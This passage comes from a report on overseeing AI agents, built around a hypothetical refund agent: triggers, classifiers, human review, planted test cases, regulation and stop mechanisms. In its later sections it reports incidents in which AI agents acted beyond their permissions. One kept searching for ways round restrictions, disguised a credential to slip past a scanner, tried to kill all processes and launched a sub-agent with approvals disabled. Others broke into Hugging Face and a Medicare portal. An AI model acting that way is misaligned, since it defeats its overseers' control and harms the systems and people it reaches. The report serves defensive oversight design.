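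Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. It also describes later changes to the classifier, which is now designed never to approve certain actions, called "hard denies", such as sending secrets outside the company. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, mainly by giving it more information about the project. These attacks were designed to find the classifier's weaknesses, so the figures aren't comparable with the earlier 17%.

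Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to deploy anything. The classifier treats such a limit as a reason to block actions that would break it, but the limit can disappear if Claude Code condenses a long conversation and drops the message. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any limit that must be guaranteed, and Claude Code applies these rules before it runs the classifier.

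### Showing the classifier what an action would do

A command's effects aren't always clear from its text. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean", which deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on the build file. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated environment and gives a model a short report of what changed. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

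Harm occurred in 19.7% of 682 simulated coding tasks with no approval step, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with other companies' models as both agent and classifier, so the 14.8% doesn't measure the product Anthropic sells. In the fairest comparison, they kept those models and replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper, and harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

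They also built pairs of tasks with identical commands, where the tool behind the command was harmless in one task and destructive in the other. Caper's approving model blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks without the report of effects and 1.0% with it. With the report, it also stopped the harmful command in 84.3% of the destructive tasks. The report reduced false alarms without the large rise in misses that auto mode's second stage caused. Each system ran each task only once.

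Caper can't undo anything that leaves the isolated environment, such as a payment. But the shop's payment software could calculate a refund without sending it, then show the classifier the amount, the destination card and the total already refunded on that order. Similarly, before Claude Code runs a command that would discard unsaved work, it checks whether there is any and tells the classifier.

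### Patterns across several actions

An agent may have good reasons to read customer records and to send an email, but doing one after the other can leak data. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, try to predict such violations. After each step, their monitor updates the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its latest action can be undone. Together these determine whether the risk level is safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated.

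Dhodapkar and Pishori used 285 recorded runs to estimate how often agents move between levels. From "mild", an agent has a 74% chance of staying there at the next step, a 13% chance of moving to "elevated" and a 13% chance of going straight to "violated". From "elevated", the chance of a violation at the next step is 7%. The chance that an agent at "mild" commits a violation within two steps is therefore

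0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.24

Within five steps it is 46%. The monitor makes this calculation separately for each type of task and intervenes when the probability passes a threshold. These are the results on 72 test runs, 38 of which contained a violation:

| Monitor | Violations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Language model judging each step | 52.6% | 38.2% |
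| The same, shown the last three steps | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |

SafetyDrift raised its alarms an average of 3.7 steps before the violation, but a much simpler rule based only on the type of task would have done just as well. Across all 357 runs, violations occurred in all 100 communication tasks, 80 of the 100 data-handling tasks, and only six of the 157 system administration and debugging tasks. Dhodapkar and Pishori kept these proportions in the test set. Flagging every communication and data-handling task before it started would therefore have caught 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%) and flagged four of the 34 safe runs (11.8%), the same rates as SafetyDrift. So the test doesn't show that following the sequence adds anything to knowing the type of task.

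The violation rate for communication tasks may also be an overestimate. The labels depend on which tools the agent used, so emailing somebody after reading sensitive data counts as a violation even if the email contains none of it. All the runs took place in simulated environments.

An operator who can describe a bad sequence exactly doesn't need to predict it, because a fixed rule can block it. For example, the shop can keep a running total of refunds for each order and block any refund that would take the total above what the customer paid.

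### Counting failures, retries and denials

Triggers based on counts don't require any understanding of the action, so they still work when the other triggers miss the problem. Auto mode has two such limits, three blocks in a row and 20 blocks in total. If 0.4% of acceptable actions are blocked by mistake, and these false alarms are independent, three acceptable actions in a row will all be blocked about once in 16 million times. The real rate is probably higher, because an agent often retries something similar after a block. But an agent that does nothing wrong will still reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 actions, so a long enough session will hit the total limit through false alarms alone.

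Qwen Code, another coding agent, also returns to manual approval after three consecutive blocks. Its documentation, *Auto Mode*, adds that the agent blocks an action if it can't reach the classifier. Otherwise, a network fault would silently switch off the trigger.

Suppose 1% of the refund agent's payments fail for ordinary reasons, such as expired cards. That is four a day, so a limit of 20 failures in total would stop a healthy agent every five days. A limit of three failures in a row would stop it only about once in seven years, but if a fault made 10% of payments fail, that limit would take nearly three days on average to trigger. A limit of eight failures in the last 100 payments would almost never trigger at a 1% failure rate and would usually trigger within a day at 10%.

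### A trigger list for the refund agent

When triggers disagree, the strictest should win. *Jev-Guard* (2026), a system for checking agents' actions, uses this order: block, then ask a person, then allow. Here is a possible list for the refund agent at level 4, with invented daily figures:

| Trigger | Kind | Response | Flagged per day | Of which wrong | If the trust score is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
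| Deleting the customer database, exporting customer data, or changing the agent's permissions or the refund policy | Fixed rule | Block | 0 | 0 | Never relax |
| Refund over $200 | Fixed rule | Ask a person | 4 | 0 | Never relax |
| Refund to a card not used for the purchase | Fixed rule | Ask a person | 6 | 1 | Never relax |
| Disputed refund without proof of purchase | Fixed rule | Ask a person | 20 | 3 | Review only a sample |
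| Refund that doesn't fit the order or the policy | Classifier | Ask a person | 6 | 1 | Under $50, flag only clear mismatches |
| Customer's third refund in 30 days | Sequence | Ask a person | 4 | 1 | Under $50, wait for the fourth |
| Refunds on one order exceed the price paid | Sequence | Block | 0 | 0 | Never relax |
| The day's refunds reach the daily ceiling | Sequence | Stop the agent and call a person | 0 | 0 | Never relax |
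| Three failed payments in a row, or eight in the last 100 | Count | Stop the agent and call a person | 0 | 0 | Never relax |

If no refund meets two conditions, these triggers together produce the 40 reviews a day and six flagged mistakes in the shop's earlier figures.

A high trust score should relax a trigger only if the agent's record measures the mistakes the trigger is meant to catch. Refunds without proof of purchase meet this test because the shop reviews 20 of them a day. Of these, 15% are now wrong, so the trigger should stay on. If a better model cut that to 2%, and the lower bound for this kind of refund rose above the cost threshold of 0.95, reviewing all 20 would cost $80 to prevent $32 of harm. The shop could then review four a day, chosen at random, for $16 plus about $26 in harm from missed mistakes. Those reviews would still provide evidence about these refunds.

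The agent's record is much weaker evidence about the other risks. Years of correct $30 refunds don't show how the agent handles a $500 one. Even if only 1% of $500 refunds are wrong, the shop loses enough on those to justify a $4 review of each one. A request to use a different card may come from somebody who has taken over a customer's account, while the agent may have dealt mostly with honest customers. An agent that could change its own permissions could remove every other trigger on the list. The count triggers are meant to detect new faults, so a good record from before a fault is no reason to relax them.

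*Hedwig* (2026) describes a system that adjusts how often a coding agent checks in, and it makes a similar distinction. When a simulated user had approved 95% of requests, the system stopped asking before low-risk plans but still asked before plans that touched security-sensitive files. A high approval rate may only reflect a careless reviewer, however, so the shop should relax triggers based on audits, and restore them in full if the CUSUM test raises an alarm or the supplier changes the model.

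## Making human review catch errors

A trigger only passes an action to a person, who then has to recognise any mistake in it. How often reviewers catch mistakes depends partly on how many alerts they get and how many of those are real.

### The review load

Suppose the refund shop relies on a single classifier with a catch rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Out of 400 refunds a day, it flags

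0.75 × 8 + 0.05 × 392 = 6 + 19.6 ≈ 26

Only six of the 26 alerts flag real mistakes. The reviews cost about $102 a day and the two mistakes the classifier misses cost $160, so the total is $262 if the reviewer recognises all six. The reviews pay for themselves only if the reviewer catches at least 21% of the flagged mistakes, since 102 ÷ (6 × 80) ≈ 0.21.

If $4 buys six minutes of a reviewer's time, 26 alerts take about two and a half hours to review. A sale with five times as many refunds would produce 128 alerts, and one person working an eight-hour day would have less than four minutes for each.

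As the agent improves, review prevents less harm and the reviewer finds errors less often. If the error rate fell from 2% to 0.5%, the classifier would still flag about 21 refunds a day, but only one or two of them would be wrong (7%, down from 23%). Reviewing them would cost $86 and prevent at most $120 of harm, so the reviewer would have to catch more than 70% of the flagged mistakes for review to be worth the cost.

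### Anthropic's test of human reviewers

In August 2026 Anthropic published the results of a test of how well people catch dangerous commands, as part of its case for making auto mode the default in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

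The vendor recorded each tester's answer, and Anthropic ran the same commands past auto mode's classifier:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. If the refund shop's reviewer caught only 13.6% of the flagged mistakes, the day's total would be $677, more than the $640 the mistakes cost with no review.

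Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Boredom or habit could explain this, but so could differences between testers, because those who approve without reading get through more prompts. Anthropic doesn't describe how the vendor decided when to present the dangerous command.

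Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the results support a change it wanted to make. The testers weren't working on their own code, and developers with their own database at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate for either method, so the catch rates don't show which is better overall. Still, a 13.6% catch rate is very low for commands meant to be obviously dangerous.

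Figures from real use suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. Claude Code users reject 3% of single permission requests, which might be right if nearly all the commands are safe. The same rate would be alarming at the refund shop, where a reviewer who refused 3% of the 26 daily alerts would refuse fewer than one a day and so miss at least five of the six mistakes.

Many users have stopped reading the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

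Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different things. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

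### Rare errors and automated advice

Independent research has found similar weaknesses in other kinds of checking. People who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) gave a simulated baggage-screening task to volunteers, who missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

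Part of the effect may come from people answering too quickly. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that most of the extra misses disappeared when people could take back their last answer. The shop could easily copy this by holding each approved refund for ten minutes, so that reviewers can cancel it if they change their minds.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it, is a separate problem. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Experience reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for the least experienced.

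These studies used images, so their percentages don't carry over to refunds or shell commands. But they suggest that a trigger with fewer false alarms saves reviewing time and may also make reviewers more accurate, because a larger share of what they see is wrong.

### Watching instead of approving

A person can also let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users move towards this as they gain experience. The share of sessions they run without any manual approval, about 20% for new users, passes 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rise from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

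Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy rather than a loss of interest, and the rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users don't just stop paying attention. But there are other possible explanations, some of which Anthropic raises itself. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction, and the default settings push newcomers towards approving every step.

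Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to give the agent missing technical context or a correction. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone. The study doesn't measure how many harmful actions users stopped or how many they noticed too late.

Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action an agent takes, since that would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Its evidence also comes mainly from software development, where people can test the result before releasing it. Of the agent actions Anthropic sampled from its customers' own systems, only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

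The refund agent finishes each refund in seconds, too fast for someone watching a screen to interrupt, and the money is hard to get back. Refunds therefore need a check before payment. The shop can use live supervision for slower work, such as a week-long project to rewrite the product descriptions.

### Fewer and larger decisions

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of single requests. This difference suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't prove that they catch more dangers in them, since a user may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

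Suppose 30 customers return kettles from the same faulty batch. The agent could send 30 separate refunds for review, at a cost of $120. Or it could ask once for permission to refund everyone who bought a kettle from this batch, up to $40 each and $1,200 in total. Even if a reviewer spent half an hour checking the batch number and the list of orders, the review would cost only $20. However, a wrong decision would affect all 30 refunds. The payment software must also check that each refund matches the approved plan, or the agent could add a customer who bought a toaster.

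How long an approval lasts also matters. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Singapore government's IMDA, describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent that Tencent built and uses. CodeBuddy reads files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a shell command can be permanent for a project. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, CodeBuddy can ask again.

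Permanent approvals are convenient, but people tend to make them too broad. Anthropic found that 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had approved all commands for a programming language such as Python. An agent can do almost anything with a Python program, so approving all Python commands is practically the same as approving everything.

Giving reviewers fewer decisions also saves money. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. This figure is second-hand and covers only one agent. Pan suggests that banks track where human checks change an action and where they only add delay, although banks may need to keep some checks for audits even if reviewers rarely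 intervene.

### What the reviewer sees

For each flagged refund, the shop's reviewer needs to see:

- what the customer bought, when, and how much they paid;
- the proposed amount, the destination card and earlier refunds on the order;
- the customer's photos or receipt;
- the part of the refund policy that applies;
- which trigger fired and why.

As with the classifier, the order and payment details should come from the shop's own records, not from the agent's summary.

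CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language, including their side effects. In one example, it tells the user that a long command will make a compressed backup of a database and leave the original unchanged. This helps people who can't read the command, but an agent that has misunderstood a command will probably explain it wrongly too. Auto mode's classifier never sees the agent's explanations, but human reviewers often need some. The shop should label these explanations as the agent's and put them below the facts from the shop's own records.

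The mammography results suggest that the sequence of information matters. For larger refunds, the shop could show the reviewer the request and the customer's order first, and reveal the agent's proposed amount only after the reviewer has entered their own. This takes longer, but if the two amounts differ, the reviewer knows what to check again.

Reviewers also need to know where the agent tends to fail. X0PA, a recruitment software company described in IMDA's framework, trains its users to expect mistakes about candidates with unusual careers or short records. Reviewers at the refund shop would be trained to expect mistakes on disputed refunds without proof of purchase, where the agent is wrong 15% of the time.

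### Time limits and the authority to refuse

A queue needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. If the shop paid every refund after 24 hours without an answer, refunds would go out unreviewed in busy weeks, when reviewers were most overloaded. IMDA suggests denying actions by default when human supervisors are unreachable, or when the agent tries something new that no approval policy covers. The shop could leave an unanswered refund request unpaid, send it to a second reviewer and tell the customer about the delay.

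The operator has to choose a default for each kind of action in case no reviewer answers, and the outcome that is easier to undo is usually the better one. Refusing can be unsafe. Suppose the agent asks to freeze an account because a thief seems to be spending the customer's store credit. If nobody answers and the default is to refuse, the credit will be gone by morning. Staff can easily unfreeze an account, so the default here should be to act.

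Reviewers must also be free to refuse requests. They will approve anything doubtful if the shop judges them by how many requests they clear an hour, if refusing a refund means writing a paragraph while approving it takes one click, or if a manager routinely overturns refusals after customers complain. The shop could ask for a short reason for every decision and judge reviewers by how many planted cases they catch.

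### Planted cases in the review queue

The approval rate and the time spent on each request are easy to record, and IMDA recommends monitoring override rates and response times. These measures can reveal a reviewer who approves everything in five seconds, but they don't show whether a slower reviewer who refuses six refunds a day is refusing the right ones. Planting requests with known errors directly measures the share of those errors that a reviewer catches.

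Suppose the shop adds two wrong refunds to the queue each day, marked in the payment software so that approving them pays nobody. After 30 days the reviewer has seen 60, at a cost of $240. If they caught 36, their catch rate is about 60%, with a plausible range of 47% to 71%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish a useful reviewer from one who catches 13.6%, but too wide to compare two reviewers at 55% and 65%. The shop also needs to plant some correct refunds, to measure how often the reviewer flags one by mistake.

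Planted cases also make mistakes less rare. With the better agent, which gets only 0.5% of refunds wrong, two planted cases a day would raise the share of wrong refunds in the queue from 7% to 15%. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. So the shop should tell reviewers immediately when they miss a planted case.

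The planted refunds must look like the agent's real mistakes. If every one has a badly forged receipt, the reviewer will learn to spot bad forgeries and may still miss a genuine receipt for the wrong order. Mistakes found by the random audits are a good source of realistic tests, once the names and dates are changed. Reviewers should know that the queue contains tests, but not which requests are tests.

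### CRiDiT's attempt to correct trust

Some researchers have tried to detect during the work itself that a person trusts a machine too much or too little. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that keeps two estimates between 0 and 1. One is how trustworthy the machine is at the moment, and the other is how much the user trusts it. The system subtracts the machine's figure from the user's:

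gap = human trust − machine trustworthiness

If the gap is above a threshold, the system classifies the user as trusting the chatbot too much and displays a warning to check the output carefully. If the gap is below zero by more than the same amount, it displays a message that the user can rely on the chatbot. The threshold was 0.06 for legal work, 0.07 for finance and 0.08 for hiring. The measure of the user's trust depends mostly on whether the user accepts the chatbot's answers, and partly on the user's own ratings.

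In one session, for example, a user without legal training had a trust level of 0.876 when the machine's figure was 0.730, a gap of +0.146. The researchers then inserted a flaw in the next answer and lowered the machine's figure to 0.492, which widened the gap to +0.384. After the user read that answer, their trust fell to 0.650, which narrowed the gap to +0.158.

Across 15 participants and 144 steps, the warnings had little visible effect. When users trusted the machine too much and saw only a warning, their trust stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps. Trust also didn't change after 16 of the 25 recorded flaws or other deteriorations.

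Corrected answers narrowed the gap between the user's trust and the machine's trust score in all six cases of excessive trust, while additional explanations narrowed it in one of four. The researchers counted each correction as good evidence about the machine, which raised its score and so reduced the gap. The smaller gap therefore doesn't mean that corrections made people more careful, and the user's own trust rose in three of the six cases. A reviewer who approves too readily would still do so, but the system would score those approvals as better justified.

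The machine's figure is the weakest part of the design. It started at 0.925 for everyone, which was the underlying model's score on the MMLU question set, and changed only when a researcher recorded something. Participants' figures started between 0.540 and 0.746, so the system classified all 15 as trusting the machine too little before they had seen any answers. Over the whole study, the thresholds put 103 of the 144 steps outside the acceptable range, and a warning that appears on most steps is easy to ignore.

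Ding and colleagues present the study as a test of their design rather than of its effect on users. A hidden researcher chose when to intervene, often after trust had begun to fall, and the participants judged a chatbot's answers on made-up tasks. Planted cases are a more direct check for the refund shop, because they measure whether the reviewer catches mistakes without estimating how much the reviewer trusts the agent.

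### What laws and official guidance require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, which include many systems used in recruitment, credit scoring and education. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect problems;
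- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve every action, but two people must separately confirm most matches from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on them. It also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so they can be "aware of automation bias" and still miss many.

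These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The refund agent probably isn't a high-risk system, but an agent that ranks job applicants in the EU probably is.

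Singapore's framework covers agents specifically but has no legal force of its own. The government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June. It asks organisations to require human approval at important points, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to regularly audit whether the oversight still works. It also recommends automatic monitoring, because continuous human supervision of every agent becomes impractical at scale.

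Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information described the framework as guidance in a written parliamentary answer of 6 May (MDDI, 2026). It said organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review. The member of parliament had also asked what would lead the government to make the framework enforceable in high-risk sectors. The ministry named no condition, and said it would keep monitoring how each sector uses agents and adjust the framework as necessary.

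On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a more technical proposal, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), together with banks and financial technology companies. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) explains that SAFR puts a checkpoint between each decision an agent makes and its execution. Before an action goes ahead, the agent must declare it, and the system must confirm that it is authorised and assess it. The system also keeps records so that people can review what happened and correct mistakes.

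The checkpoint can be automatic. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) explains that financial agents increasingly act too fast for people to intervene, so institutions need automatic safeguards that keep the agents within set limits. A bank can still escalate selected actions to its staff. Baker McKenzie stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what MAS expects from the firms it supervises, and that it doesn't indicate what future guidance will contain.

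## Pausing, restricting or stopping the agent

When a trigger fires or a reviewer finds a serious mistake, the operator's options range from blocking a single action, such as a refund, to cutting the agent off completely. A stronger intervention prevents more harm if the alarm is real, but it interrupts more good work and is more likely to leave a task half done.

### From one refusal to a full stop

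The mildest intervention is to deny one action and let the agent carry on. A single failed check is enough evidence for a denial, for example when a refund exceeds the price paid, but the denial must come before the money leaves. Denying an action partway through a task can still do harm. If the agent cancels an order and the payment software then blocks the refund, the customer has neither the goods nor the money.

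Requiring approval for every refund suits a moderate rise in errors, such as one that sets off the CUSUM alarm. An error rate of 6% costs the shop little more than full review would, so it can take a day to confirm the problem first. The main harm of full review is the queue it creates, because 400 reviews a day at six minutes each take 40 hours, and tired reviewers miss more errors.

If all the mistakes come from one tool, the shop can remove that tool within minutes without interrupting the rest of the agent's work. The agent may then look for another way to get the same result. Without its store-credit tool, for example, it might refund the cards of customers who should have received credit.

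A pause freezes the agent between actions and saves its work so that it can resume. Weak evidence can justify a short pause because it costs little. The agent issues about 17 refunds an hour, so if each delayed refund costs the shop $1 in complaints, an hour's pause costs $17. An attacker who controlled the agent could take 17 × $200 = $3,400 in that hour, even at its normal pace, so pausing is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 0.5%. A long pause raises the risk of refunding customers twice, because staff may refund some of those waiting. The agent must therefore reread the records before it resumes.

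It makes sense to hand a task to a person when it must be finished and the agent can't finish it. At a shop, for example, a disputed refund can usually wait until morning, but a thief spending a customer's store credit has to be stopped sooner. The person needs a list of what the agent has already done, taken from the shop's own records, to avoid repeating a step.

Undoing changes requires more precise evidence, because the operator must know which changes were wrong. For example, restoring a database from that morning's backup would remove the agent's mistakes but also every order placed since. The operator must also act before other people rely on the change. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that found a faster way to train a small language model. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but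 it also submitted them to a public competition. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

The strongest intervention is to revoke all the agent's access, which is justified when there are signs that an attacker controls the agent or that it is working around its limits. This has to happen within seconds, because an agent that can issue a refund every 1.5 seconds could issue 200 in the five minutes it might take to reach a manager, or $40,000 at the limit of $200 per refund. Once its access is revoked, the agent can't fix what it has done, so staff need their own access to every system it uses.

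### Half-finished work

Suppose the payment company sends a customer a $60 refund, and the shop stops the agent before the agent marks the refund as paid. Whoever takes over sees the refund listed as unpaid and pays it again. The usual protection is to give each refund a unique reference number and have the payment company reject any second payment with the same number.

Stopping an agent partway through a data migration can leave conflicting records. If the agent has moved 6,000 of 10,000 customer accounts from one system to another when it stops, some staff may update the old copy of an account while others update the new one. The operator should divide the work into batches that either finish completely or have no effect, and should normally stop the agent between batches. An immediate stop is better when the current batch is causing damage, for instance by overwriting good records.

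### A stop that the agent can't prevent

Telling the agent to stop is unreliable because it depends on the model following the instruction. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. A stop program that runs under the agent's own user account isn't safe either. In one incident, all the model's commands were hanging, so it issued a command to end every process it had permission to end. The command timed out, but it could otherwise have shut down any monitor running under the same account.

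The shop should therefore build the stop into the payment software and the gateway that handles the agent's tool calls. Both should hold the passwords themselves and refuse every request from an agent marked as stopped.

The stop must also work when no person is available. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI concluded afterwards that safeguards must operate as fast as the agents do. An automatic trigger should be able to pause the agent or revoke its access without waiting for anyone, but restarting it should always require a person. If work can't safely be left until morning, the operator should prepare ordinary software to wind it down, for example by finishing or reversing the current batch and unlocking the customer accounts.

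Stopping the main agent may leave other work running. The refund agent might have asked a second agent to trace a parcel, scheduled an email for tomorrow and left three payments in a queue. The operator may not know about every sub-agent. In one of OpenAI's incidents, a model started a second coding agent with approval requests switched off, to reach a tool it could have used without switching them off.

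Every sub-agent and queued action should carry the identifier of the original task, so that one command can cancel them all. Permissions that expire after five minutes unless the gateway renews them will eventually stop any sub-agent the operator has missed. The payment software should also check the agent's status again just before it pays. Shajari's numbered permissions, which invalidate old approvals after a demotion, would also invalidate them after a stop.

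### A decision table for the refund agent

| What the shop sees | Response | How soon | Harm to guard against |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refund would exceed the price paid | Deny it and let the agent continue | Before payment | A cancelled order with no refund |
| The CUSUM test raises an alarm | Require approval for every refund | The same day | Overloaded reviewers |
| Store credit goes to the wrong accounts | Remove the store-credit tool | Within minutes | The agent pays customers another way |
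| Three payments in a row fail, eight of the last 100 fail, or the day's refunds reach the ceiling | Pause automatically and call a person | Before the next payment | Duplicate payments after the restart |
| The agent keeps asking a customer for a receipt they have already sent | Hand the case to staff | The same day | Staff repeat a step or miss one |
| A faulty update pays 30 customers twice | Pause, then reverse the duplicates | Pause at once; check each case before reversing it | Taking back money that a customer was owed |
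| After a block, the agent tries another route to customer data or to its own permissions | Revoke all access and call a person | Within seconds | Unfinished work and lost evidence |

Any staff member should be able to pause the agent, because a mistaken pause costs only about $17 an hour at first. After a few hours, the shop should choose between full review and handling the refunds by hand.

### OpenAI's long-running model

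OpenAI's account, published on 20 July 2026, concerns an internal model that can work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited use inside the company, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests hadn't revealed. Previous models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. It spent an hour finding the weakness that let it make the public submission. In another task, a scanner blocked its attempt to recover other systems' private solutions, so the model disguised a login credential to get past it.

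OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses low-severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

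The order of these steps is sensible, but the published evidence is thin. OpenAI doesn't report the catch rate, the false alarm rate or the number of replays. Even if it had replayed 20 incidents and caught every one, the true miss rate could be as high as 14%. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model doesn't always repeat the same action in a replay. And a monitor designed around particular incidents may do well on those but miss new ones.

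One of the misses that OpenAI called low-severity was a command to end every process. The command had no effect only because it timed out, so an operator should grade a miss by what the missed action could have done.

Letting the user decide whether to continue is also a weakness, because someone waiting for a result has a reason to dismiss the warning. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. At the refund shop, someone other than the manager whose refunds are waiting should decide whether to lift a pause.

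### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's monitoring of other agents was inadequate at the time. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company learned of the July break-in a week later. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

An incident in Australia took much longer to come to light. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in parliament:

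| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident after reviewing old runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |

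OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The government's systems hadn't detected the agent's access to the health portal, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The agent had obtained the data in June, so no stopping rule could have helped in August. Just before obtaining it, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. A trigger that responded to that failed attempt could have stopped the agent before it reached the Medicare portal.

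Early detection matters even when harm builds up slowly. At the refund shop, CUSUM takes about 15 days to detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 6%, and the extra mistakes cost about $53 an hour. Detecting the rise one day sooner would save $1,280, while cutting the time from alarm to response from one hour to one minute would save about $52.

Late reporting did further damage, because Services Australia couldn't fix a weakness it didn't know about. OpenAI took another 29 days to send the email and addressed it to an inbox for public tips, where it sat for almost 36 hours. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said it was "better to inform, even with partial information", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

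Kwon also told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounds if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed the company to tell the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. That is much shorter than 83 days, but it is the time OpenAI took to tell the government, which may differ from the time it took to stop the agent.

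An operator should decide in advance which organisations to call after an incident, and keep a named contact at each. For the refund shop, that means at least the payment company, the bank and the agent's supplier. The Australian government plans to legally require AI companies to report such incidents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

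### Before a restart

Before restarting a stopped agent, the shop should record:

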